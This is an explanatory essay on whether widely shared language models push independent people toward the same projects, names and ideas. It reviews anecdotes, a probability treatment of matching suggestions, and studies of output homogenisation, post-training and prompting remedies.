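# Do shared language models lead independent people to build the same things?

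## The observation and four possible explanations

Many people who write software now use the same few language models, both to decide what to make and to make it. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then adapted to answer requests. In *Latent Powers*, a blog post of 5 September, Armin Ronacher (2026) asked whether these shared models lead people to build the same things while each believes the idea is their own. He suspects an effect called convergence, or homogenisation, in which work by different people becomes more alike than it would otherwise have been. This is hard to show, because two similar projects prove little without some idea of how similar they would have been without the models.

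Ronacher, a software developer, wanted to see whether a cheap CarPlay dongle could run software other than what it came with. CarPlay is Apple's system for using an iPhone through a car's screen, and the dongle is a small adapter that carries video and sound between the two. He asked two models, Fable and Sol, what he could do with the dongle, and whether he should use a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer, instead. He learned from that conversation about CatPlay, a project that reimplements the CarPlay protocol and runs on Carlinkit adapters. The models made other suggestions, but CatPlay looked like the best starting point. He bought a Carlinkit adapter and had it a day later, but its chip was different from the one CatPlay's author had used. He writes that he gave up on many projects like this in the past. This time he worked out with Sol and a third model, Kimi K3, how to replace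 the device's software and run CatPlay on the unfamiliar chip.

Then he mentioned CarPlay to an acquaintance, who had recently decided to try something similar and connect his own AI agent to his car. Around the same time, the acquaintance had also learned from the models that people were hacking CarPlay devices and that he could do it too.

Ronacher says both men wanted to tinker with their cars, and the models supplied a way to do it. "I did not find or decide on CatPlay, the model did," he writes of himself. He doesn't report that the acquaintance also ended up with CatPlay. The hobby did not originate with the models, since GitHub, where programmers share code, lists a project to reverse-engineer Carlinkit dongles that was last updated in April 2024. But the models may have introduced this niche hobby to two people who would not have looked for it themselves.

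Ronacher's other example is the format of reports written by models. When Lucas Meijer proposed having a model write its reports in HTML, the language of web pages, rather than Markdown, a plain-text notation, Ronacher thought the idea was fairly unique. Within months, HTML had become the default for many people, and he suspects that companies increasingly train their models to produce it.

Ronacher leaves the cause open. Perhaps people are drawing the same latent capabilities out of the same models, or the models led people to prompt them that way. Perhaps the ideas spread through Twitter and other communities, or the cases are unrelated. He also allows that the things everyone is building may be obvious. The post contains one developer's anecdotes and a question, but no measurements. Like most coincidence stories, it also omits the cases that didn't match, since Ronacher would have had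 no reason to write about an acquaintance whose conversations with a model had led to something different.

### The terms in the question

A prompt is the text a user gives to a model. The model predicts the next piece of text, adds it, and repeats until it has a full response. As *the magic is in the language* explains, a model fresh from its first training can write believable prose, but people can't do much with it yet. Further training, called post-training, nudges it towards following instructions and using tools, and shapes how it answers users.

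A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and edits code in a project over many steps. O'Mahony (2025), in *Building your own CLI Coding Agent with Pydantic-AI*, distinguishes such agents from chatbots and autocomplete by their ability to read code, run tests and change a codebase. Someone using a chatbot has to copy each suggestion into the project by hand, whereas an agent edits the project directly and makes many small decisions that nobody discussed.

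A default is whatever a model produces or chooses when the user leaves a matter open, as with those small decisions. In a simple case, *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* describes asking three companies' models for a funny joke and getting the same one from each, about why scientists don't trust atoms (they make up everything). Defaults in code are harder to see. Schipper (2026), in *Nobody asked for it*, gave 23 models the same three programming tasks. One task involved an API (an interface for other programs), and in 69 of its 83 runs the agent added a field recording when each entry was created, though the instructions had not mentioned one. A delegated choice is a decision that the user does not specify and the model therefore makes.

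A latent capability is something a model can already do that users have not yet asked of it. Elicitation means getting the model to show it, and the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives the range of methods as running from carefully written prompts to access to outside tools. The coding agent Claude Code began this way, according to *I Built Claude Code Before Claude Code Existed*. In September 2024 the engineer Boris Cherny joined Anthropic, gave its model Claude access to a file system, and watched it find its way through a codebase by following the references from one file to the next. He called the situation "product overhang": the ability was there, and nobody had yet built the program around it. (The same essay describes a person in Donegal arriving at much the same design at about the same time.)

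The evidence that models can have unused abilities is firmer. One way to measure a model is to let it try a problem k times and count a success if any attempt is right. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which models without post-training matched or beat their post-trained versions on this measure once k was large enough. The post-trained models were more reliable on those problems, but the models without post-training could already solve them occasionally. For Ronacher's question, this means a thousand users may have access to the same unused ability for months, and one good prompt or new tool can then reveal it to all of them.

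### Four explanations

At least four things could produce the pattern Ronacher describes, and several can be at work in a single project.

Of the four explanations, he worries most about the shared default, in which many people ask similar questions and receive the same answer. In February 2026 Tim Schipper named his word game Glyphfall, then kept finding other projects with that name, including an arena shooter and a dungeon crawler. Schipper reports in *Why AI gives everyone the same name* (2026) that GitHub had no repository called Glyphfall before 2026 and fifteen by November, and that two of the other developers told him an AI had come up with the name. He then asked 19 models to name a game drawn in text characters. Glyphfall appeared in 13 of the 59 runs, from nine different models, and was first on the list in 11 of those 13. *Substrate-Mediated Convergence and the Loss of Epistemic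 Self-Correction* distinguishes this kind of convergence, which requires no contact between people, from an echo chamber, where people repeat each other.

A new capability works differently, because the users may bring the idea themselves and the model only makes it feasible. In July 2026 two groups of cryptographers submitted proofs of the same result within three hours of each other. Both credited the core ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released. The result concerns encrypting a message so that nobody can split it into two usable copies. One of the researchers, Seyoon Ragavan, had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed. But Hall, in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, also found that Ragavan and Amit Sahai, a member of the other group, had heard the question posed at the same institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Hearing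 it there largely explains why both groups tried a problem that the new model had suddenly made solvable for them.

That talk is a case of social spread, in which an idea passes from person to person through posts, talks or conversation. Companies do the same on a larger scale. *Is all software converging* observes that within a few weeks Linear, which makes an issue tracker, declared issue tracking dead, Figma opened its design canvas to coding agents, and Notion released its own agents, all in nearly identical language. The essay attributes this mostly to copying, which is easy and which competition rewards. That is also an impression, though product teams probably do watch their rivals closely. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026), a study of naming habits in code on GitHub, provides firmer evidence. In most of the programming languages it covers, newer repositories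 differ less from one another in naming style than older ones did, yet repositories whose owners are close in the network of collaborators still resemble each other more. A shared model could explain the general narrowing but not the resemblance among collaborators' code, which suggests that people still pick things up from each other, or at least work on similar projects.

Common need is the dullest explanation and probably the one people most often forget. A coding agent starts each session with no memory of the last one. In *I built a self-managing memory system for Claude Code*, Sammii describes building a memory for the agent after having to explain the same context again and again. *Seven Claude Code Tools Shipped This Week* presents another project, claude-mem, as a solution to the same problem. Anyone who uses these agents daily will meet this problem, and people can think of writing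 things down for next time without a model's help. *The Great Convergence* (2026) extends the argument to the agents themselves. More than a dozen agents, from different companies and with different interfaces, now follow the same basic sequence of steps, and the article attributes this to a shared problem with hard constraints. That is reasonable, but these companies also read each other's announcements, so the similarity alone can't show whether it came from the shared problem or from the companies influencing each other.

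### What exactly is converging

Much of the disagreement comes from not specifying what "the same thing" means. In *Why is every agent orchestrator the exact same app?*, Åberg Kultalahti (2026) complains that programs for running several coding agents at once are all alike, and his complaint covers four separate levels of similarity.

| Level | What is alike | In the agent orchestrators |
|---|---|---|
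| Project | What people set out to make | A desktop program for running several coding agents side by side |
| Approach | How it solves the problem | A separate working copy of the code for each task |
| Tools | The components it uses | Electron or Tauri for the window, xterm.js for the terminal, Monaco for the editor |
| Format or style | How the result looks or reads | A dark-mode sidebar, with a panel showing changes to the code |

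He suggests a cause for nearly every row. In his account, when an app takes only a weekend to build, people build the first obvious thing they think of, and nobody questions the premise that the user's job is to watch agents type. He thinks the choice of tools comes from the models, because coding agents wrote many of the programs that wrap them, and an agent asked for such a program will choose the same parts "every single time". He didn't test this, so "every single time" is a guess, though it could be checked.

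Things can be alike at one level and different at another. The Glyphfalls share a name but are different games. In the CarPlay case, the two men's projects were alike, but it was Ronacher's approach that came from a model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) found that entries to programming contests on the site Kaggle grew more alike between 2019 and mid-2026 in how the code was written, but not in their strategies for solving the problem. So evidence of similar wording or layout isn't enough to show that ideas are similar too. Ronacher's fear is mostly about projects, the level at which it is hardest to say what people would have done without a shared model.

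### Others who report it, and some who don't

Before Ronacher, *LLMs Pre-Commodify Ideas* described a similar experience in June 2026, involving an essay's central analogy. A colleague had sent the writer a paper by Warren Devine on why factories took decades to gain much from electricity. At first they only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, and the gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. The writer and the colleague saw a parallel with how companies were adopting AI. Days later, other people were drawing the same comparison from the same paper. The writer rules out coincidence and faster diffusion, and presumes that everyone got the comparison from a language model. That conclusion is too hasty, because the writer got the paper from a colleague. The other example is stronger evidence. "Stigmergy", a term for coordination through traces left in a shared environment,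 was suddenly appearing everywhere, and when the writer asked one person who had written about it where the analogy came from, that person said it came from AI.

The feeling is older than the current models, though. *Convergence* (2026) quotes a 2023 podcast about how people all over the world were building the same thing from the same materials at the same time. Either the effect began early, or builders in a fashionable field tend to feel this way.

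Brown (2026), in *Where the New Ideas in AI Are Showing Up*, began by conceding that most of what he saw people building was a private replacement for a paid tool, a free clone, or something made because it had become easy to make. He then noted that he had been looking at app stores, GitHub and the social media feeds of people who build in public, all of which are visible by design. Elsewhere he found a lung drug in a late-stage trial, with its target and molecule both found using AI, and a machine-learning weather model in daily use. These cases are evidence against the charge that AI has killed new ideas. But specialist organisations produced them over years, so they are of little help in explaining what two hobbyists do when tinkering with their cars.

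Brown reports that developers submitted 235,800 new apps to Apple's App Store between January and March 2026, 84% more than in the same months of 2025. This increase matters more here than he suggests, because it would produce more matching apps even if the mix of ideas had not changed. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of apps, so if any two apps were as likely to match as before, there would be about 3.4 times as many matching pairs (1.84 × 1.84). People would then run into their own idea more often, which may explain some of the running joke Ronacher mentions, that all AI builders are working on the same things.

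Other developers see the opposite effect, with agents helping people make software that fits one person. Almaer (2026), in *Open Source May Be More Important Than Ever*, quotes David Singleton, who says that about 60% of what he uses on his new phone is apps he made himself with coding agents. *two things i believe about coding agents* (2026) praises a presentation program that Simon Willison made for a single event. The program is so specific to his needs that only a dozen people might want it, and the time to build it could not have been justified before. These too are anecdotes, from skilled people who knew what they wanted. They also concern what people choose to build, and an app that only one person wants can still have the same components as everyone else's, including the same unrequested date field.

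## Why a model gives many users the same suggestion

A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes the possible replies as a tree that branches at every token, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities along its branch. If a model opens with "habit" with probability 0.4 and follows it with "tracker" with probability 0.9, it proposes a habit tracker in those words 36% of the time. The probability of the idea itself is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that express it, however they are worded. A setting called temperature can make the token probabilities more uneven or more even, and at 1.0 it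 leaves them unchanged.

### The chance of a match

Suppose two people put the same question to a model in separate sessions and each gets one idea. If an idea has probability p, both people get it with probability p × p. Summing this over all the ideas gives the chance that they get the same one:

chance of a match = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If a model has ten equally likely ideas, the chance that two users get the same one is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If it instead has one idea with probability 0.3 and seventy others with probability 0.01 each, the chance is 0.3² + 70 × 0.01² = 0.097, which is almost the same despite the 71 possible ideas. The common idea accounts for 0.09 of that 0.097.

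Researchers often summarise diversity with the effective number, which is the number of equally common options that would be as diverse as the observed ones. It equals e to the power H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. Ten equally likely ideas have an effective number of exactly 10. The lopsided case has an effective number of about 36, yet two users would match about as often as if there were ten equally likely ideas. Rare ideas raise the entropy but do little to prevent matches, so it helps to know the share of the top answer as well.

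Matches quickly become likely as a group grows. Among ten users, the idea with probability 0.3 reaches nobody with probability 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028 and exactly one person with probability 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ = 0.121, so it reaches at least two with probability 0.85. By the same calculation, Glyphfall, the game name that appeared in 13 of Schipper's 59 runs, would reach at least two of ten people with probability 0.68 if each person asked one of his models at random.

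Many users can get the same suggestion even if the model rarely makes it. A suggestion that appears once in 10,000 sessions will reach about 100 people if a million ask. Each of them has good reason to think the idea is unusual, because someone who repeated the question a thousand times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it again. If ten friends all asked, the chance of two of them getting it would be less than one in a million. The hundred would only find each other somewhere like GitHub or an app store. A million users is a realistic number, since *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users by July 2025.

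Among a million users, a hundred strangers would end up with the same project even if the model's answers varied widely, or if everyone had thought for themselves without a model. Their match therefore doesn't show that the model's answers are narrow. Narrow answers matter more in explaining coincidences among a few people who know each other, like the one between Ronacher and his acquaintance.

These calculations all assume that everybody asks the same question. Real users mention their own hardware, hobbies and half-formed plans, and each detail changes the probabilities. Users also ignore many of the suggestions they get, so the chance that two people build the same idea is lower than the calculated chance that both receive it.

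### One-word answers from 105 models

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) replaced the invented probabilities with measured ones. He wrote 96 prompts that ask for a one-word reply, such as "Name a tree", and ran each one eight times on each of 105 models from more than twenty developers, using a fresh session each time. One-word answers can be checked for a match, so nobody had to judge how similar two texts were.

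Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. Answers varied much more in some categories, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23%. But when the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". If two people each asked a randomly chosen one of these models for a tree, both would get oak about 90% of the time.

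Parikh also ran the prompts without the one-word limit, because the limit might have forced the models into stock answers. Oak was still the most common answer, again with 95%. Painters were an exception, with Picasso most common in the one-word answers and Vincent van Gogh in the longer ones.

Parikh compared the models with people in 20 of the categories, using a published study in which American students had listed as many members of a category as they could. He counted only each student's first answer. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. In the 14 categories with full data, he gave each model a single vote, to match the one answer from each student. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

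The two procedures differ. Students around 2004 were also a narrow group, but a broader sample would probably have made the gap larger. The students had shared habits too. When asked to name a country, 66% of them named the United States, which the models named twice in 820 answers.

Models that don't give the most common answer usually give the same alternative. When a model did not name ketchup as a condiment, it named mustard 91% of the time. The models also rarely gave some answers that are common among people. Orange was 14% of the students' first answers for a fruit, but only 3 of the models' 828.

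The census is good evidence that different companies' models share defaults on short, open questions. It can't show how far that extends to a long conversation about what to build, because its prompts leave out everything a person would say about a project, and a request for a tree doesn't need an original answer.

### Longer answers and the Artificial Hivemind

Longer answers rarely match word for word, so researchers compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's content. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

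Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended queries from real conversations with a chatbot and collected 50 answers to each query from each of 25 models. For every model and query, they averaged the similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 71% and 82% for different pairs of models. (These are cosine similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and not the share of answers that were the same.)

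Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same one. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, used several of the same phrases to describe a collection of iPhone cases. The best-known example comes from a prompt for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters on a two-dimensional plot of the answers, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

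Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues pointed out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026) that these similarities lacked a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which score only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two answers to the same question share a subject, much of their vocabulary and usually a format, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

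The share of different-idea pairs that also scored above 0.8 was 20% when a language model decided which ideas were different and 32% when a clustering algorithm did. A high score is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. But this doesn't fully explain the high scores in the original study, where same-prompt pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did.

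The critics also collected 750 new answers about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other comparisons appeared less often, and some answers used more than one. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study, 90.2% compared time to a river and only 3.3% to weaving. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but strangers would still often get the same idea. Two people who each drew one of the 750 answers at random would both get a river about 65% of the time.

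Time, however, was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Across all twelve, the most common idea still accounted for 48% of the answers they could classify, which is a lot for a creative prompt.

Neither team measured what people would write. The comparison of time to a river goes back to Heraclitus, so a model that repeats it may just be reflecting human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers to three prompts from people online, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and left them out.

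Jiang and colleagues have since reworded parts of their paper. They had described "just two primary clusters", but the caption of the time plot now describes two "visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". They now call the comparison with unrelated prompts a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline". They had also concluded that the remedy had to come from training, which Schaeffer and colleagues disputed by showing that rewording the prompt raised the measured diversity. Jiang and colleagues now count both training and changes to how a finished model generates its answers as important parts of the solution.

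### Models compared with people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025), of Duke University and the Technion, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and to a human baseline of 102 people. Their main comparison used seven of the models, each from a different developer. They measured how varied the answers were within each group using cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a higher number means more varied answers.

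| Test | Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | List creative uses for an object such as a book or a fork | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward flow | From a starting word, keep writing the next word that comes to mind | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent association | List ten words that are as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were much more alike than the people's on all three tests. Individually, they were about as original as the people's, and slightly more original on two of the tests. A person using one model would therefore have little reason to notice the similarity, which appears only when many answers are compared.

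Schaeffer's objection is weaker here because people and models answered the same prompts. Wenger and Kenett also worried that differences in form were skewing their results, since models tended to write longer answers. When they kept only the one-word answers on the alternative uses test, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. That gap is about half the original one, so the original figures probably overstate the difference in ideas, but a clear difference remains.

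Wenger and Kenett recruited the human participants online, so some might have used a chatbot. That would have made people's answers look more alike and hidden part of the effect. To check, they compared these participants with people from older studies, who had taken the tests in person before chatbots became popular, and found broadly similar variety. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), reaches the same conclusion.

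Switching to another company's model would not have added much variety. On the alternative uses test, the average distance between five versions of Meta's Llama was 0.441, compared with 0.445 between the unrelated models, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The test probably exaggerates the similarity users would see, because every model received the same bare instructions, while each person brought their own memories and interests. In ordinary use, users supply some of that variety through what they type.

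It is less clear whether newer models are more alike. Patel and colleagues compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing only models from different providers. On the alternative uses test, the average distance between models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest to below 0.40 among the latest. On the 100 queries from the Hivemind study, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They took one answer per model for each prompt and did not control for length. Length may have affected the results, since in the earlier Duke tests a prompt that produced longer answers also made the models look more alike.

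Parikh avoided this problem by using single words, and found no general trend after separating small models from large ones. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while several recent Claude models became less conventional. The claim that models have remained alike is therefore safer than the claim that they are becoming more alike.

### Where the concentration comes from

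Developers train their models on much of the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) names Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, as a likely shared source, and also points to similar training goals and overlapping post-training methods. In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger says that commercial models have all learned from "the entirety of the internet". Her wording is imprecise, but the overlap is surely large.

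Word frequency mostly doesn't predict which answer models give most often. Parikh compared the models' answers in 96 categories with a list of word frequencies. The top answer had the highest listed frequency of all the words the models gave in only 14 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet carrot made up 92% of the answers for a vegetable and potato appeared 4 times in 828. If models had drawn their answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have made up 12% of answers on average instead of 63%. Models may instead favor words that often appear as examples of their category, but nobody has shown this.

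**Base models.** A base model is one that has had no post-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked whether its answers are already concentrated. They began with open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of post-training. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. After this stage, average similarity was already above 0.7 for most of the Hivemind queries, and later stages added only a little. Different ideas also score about 0.7, so this result is weak evidence about ideas. The paper's other experiments counted ideas directly.

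In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small Llama base model on about a thousand examples. Thirty of these showed only the format of a metaphor and avoided the test topics. The model then produced 100 metaphors for each of five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For every topic except hope, one comparison was clearly the most common, although it did not appear in the fine-tuning data.

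The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor was already the model's most common one, its share of the answers rose to between 48% and 92%. When it was the sixth most common, its share reached only 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt food metaphors, which it had never produced before. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, it still most often compared time to a river.

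Finally, the researchers tested base models with no fine-tuning. When asked only to complete a metaphor about time, the models gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. The researchers then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might say. With that opening, Llama used a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo and Qwen used a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. These agreements between separately trained models are the best sign that the shared text is responsible.

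Fortier and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens existing concentration but does not introduce it. In their own tests, five to seven copies were enough for the implausible time metaphor to take hold, and commercial fine-tuning uses far more data than they did. They also studied only metaphors, on five topics.

Post-training can make a base model's common answers much more dominant. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the small version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through its training stages. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured diversity with embeddings. The Think version, which reasons before answering, lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions written by just two other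 models. The Instruct version, starting from the fine-tuned Think model, was trained on more varied examples, which reduced the loss to 38%, but preference training then removed another 23 percentage points. Both versions ended with a little over a third of the original diversity.

Preference training can narrow a model's answers even when people like several of them equally. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers. In the standard form of this training, the ideal result is each answer's original probability multiplied by e^(score/β) and then rescaled, where β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 0.2 more than another that was equally likely before training ends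 up about seven times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4).

Reward models do seem to give slightly different scores to equally good answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of answers to open-ended questions. Reward models' scores agreed with the human ratings noticeably less when people had rated the answers about equally. If a reward model scores one of two equally good ideas slightly higher, training makes that idea the language model's default suggestion.

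Training that narrows a model's answers can also improve them. In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, stories from the two post-trained versions of Olmo beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples to imitate, kept 93% of the base model's diversity but won only about half of the story comparisons. On tasks with a right answer, some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes.

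**Data shared between developers.** Olmo's training also shows how one company's defaults can get into another's model. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote the examples for Think, and the data for Instruct included answers from three of OpenAI's GPT models. Outsiders can see this because Olmo's developers publish their data. Most companies do not, so Jiang and colleagues could only offer shared data as a possible explanation for the overlaps they found.

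"Serendipity" may have spread this way. When Parikh asked the base version of a larger Olmo model to pick a word, none of its 199 valid answers was "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%. He found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of these involved an artificial tool for producing random words, which returned "serendipity" most often. Later training reduced the word's share to 2%. The model seems to have learned this answer during fine-tuning, though the evidence is only a correlation.

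Developers can also undo some of this concentration. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3-0324 gave the same answer eight times out of eight in 35 of Parikh's categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. So the degree of concentration depends heavily on what a company does after training the base model. Product settings also affect how conventional the answers are. Parikh tested 25 models that can answer with or without reasoning first, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it.

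### Asking for something different

If the rarer ideas are still in the model, a better prompt might bring them out. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to a plain request for a metaphor, on twelve topics and 15 models. One asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most models would answer and then answer differently. All five raised diversity on most of the embedding measures. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35%.

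The prompts clearly made the top idea less dominant, but it is unclear whether they produced more ideas or only stranger wording. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the share of answers that could not be classified roughly doubled.

Changing how the software draws its tokens has less support as a way to make answers more varied. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which its inventors had promoted for this purpose, and 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They took this as a sign that the problem was hard to fix. But Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the inventors' own human evaluations and found no evidence that min-p increases diversity, so its failure is a poor guide to how other methods would perform.

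Wenger and Kenett changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Telling the models to be imaginative raised the average distance between their answers from 0.459 to 0.503. Asking for bold and original answers, and promising $200 for the best score, raised it to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. An instruction to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.492, so some of the improvement may come from any change to the usual instructions.

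*IDEAFix* (2026) found the same pattern when it tested prompts meant to free models from obvious solutions. Individual ideas became more novel, but the models' proposals remained similar to one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit" instead of a fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12. But durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%, so two people asking for an unusual fruit would still get the same one about 31% of the time. If project ideas work the same way, people who ask for an unusual idea will often get the same one. Adding details that only one user could supply should make the suggestions vary more, because it changes the question, but none of these experiments tested that.

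## How a suggestion becomes a person's project

Two people who get the same suggestion from a model still have several chances to end up with different projects. Ronacher asked the models an open question, got a few options, chose one, and made it work with their help. People may later forget that the idea came from a model, although Ronacher did not.

How often a shared list of suggestions leads two people to build the same thing depends on how many people use the list and how evenly they choose from it. Suppose every user sees the same five options and picks one at random. Two users then pick the same one 20% of the time. If only half of all users build something from the list and the rest build something else, the figure drops to 0.5 × 0.5 × 20% = 5%, because both users have to follow the suggestion to match. If everyone builds from the list, but 60% take the first option and 10% take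 each of the others, the figure rises to 40%.

### The question and the first options

The content of the user's question affects everything that follows. For *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked 121 people online to suggest ten fitness product ideas each, one at a time. They kept the 99 who had spent little time on other screens, where a chatbot might have helped them. They gave much the same request to GPT-4o in 99 fresh sessions. A model sorted every idea by area of fitness, psychological need and form of product, which allows 810 combinations. The people's 990 ideas covered 208 combinations, and GPT-4o's covered 89.

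The researchers had good reason not to rely on embeddings. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity score of 0.71 because GPT-4o described both in terms of sensors and an app. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37 because they were worded differently. On one embedding measure, the gap between people and the model looked two to three times as large as it did with categories.

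Within a single list, people and GPT-4o were equally repetitive, with each further idea adding about one new category. But first ideas varied more between people than between GPT-4o's lists. In groups of ten, people's first ideas covered an average of 14.3 of the 28 categories, while GPT-4o's covered 8.7 and those of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol covered 4.2. The minimum is 3, because every idea falls into exactly three categories. Ten strangers who each took Sol's first idea would therefore have very few kinds of product between them. These results cover one topic and two models from one company, so they don't establish that newer models generally produce a narrower range of ideas.

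Deng and colleagues attribute the variety among people's ideas to each person knowing a different small part of what there is to know. A birdwatcher, for example, might propose a hiking app that follows the migration seasons. A model has learned from everyone at once, and without further information it tends to give typical answers. To test this explanation, the researchers gave each GPT-4o session a different persona drawn at random from a public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. With these personas, the model's ideas covered 208 combinations, exactly as many as the people's. Personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs raised the number only to 164.

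So details about a person can make a model's suggestions vary, even if they have nothing to do with creativity. But here the researchers supplied the details. Real users have to think to mention them, and many just type the question. The random personas also produced less varied first ideas with Sol than with GPT-4o.

Follow-up questions also help. A user who asks GPT-4o for ten ideas in one session will see roughly 12 categories, gaining about one new category per idea. That is more than ten users would see between them if each stopped at the first idea. Deng and colleagues also had the model draft ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and then write them up. Across 83 sessions, this raised the number of combinations from 85 to 152. Adding the random personas raised it to 240, while the same number of people produced 196. People's ideas did not become more varied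 when they followed a similar procedure.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) studied a task closer to choosing a project than asking for fitness products, where the topic is already settled. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and used a model to identify the earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. They then asked nine models to propose a new study from the same earlier papers. About 12% of the published papers set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' proposals. A student who asks for a research idea will therefore often be told to combine two existing approaches.

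That comparison probably overstates the difference. The prompt contained a few papers and an instruction to look for gaps across them, which encourages proposals to connect things. The human authors had not started from such a list.

### What people do with the options

In early experiments, people's work became more alike even though they were free to reject or change what the model offered. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write short stories, some with ideas from a model and some without. In the data published with the study, 600 evaluators assessed 293 stories. They found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative. Those stories were also more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma,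 because each writer benefits from using the model but the range of stories shrinks.

In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) looked more closely at what people did with the suggestions. They recruited 36 people and analysed results from 33. Each participant had eight minutes for each of four tasks, such as making a stuffed toy more fun or imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak. They used ChatGPT for two of the tasks and, for the other two, Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt with instructions like "Turn it upside down".

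People's ideas were closer to the group's average when they used ChatGPT (a distance of 0.24) than when they used the cards (0.28). The difference was 0.47 standard deviations and only just reached statistical significance. Each person's own ideas were as varied with ChatGPT as with the cards. Anderson and colleagues suggest this is because people can notice and reduce repetition in their own list, but can't see anyone else's.

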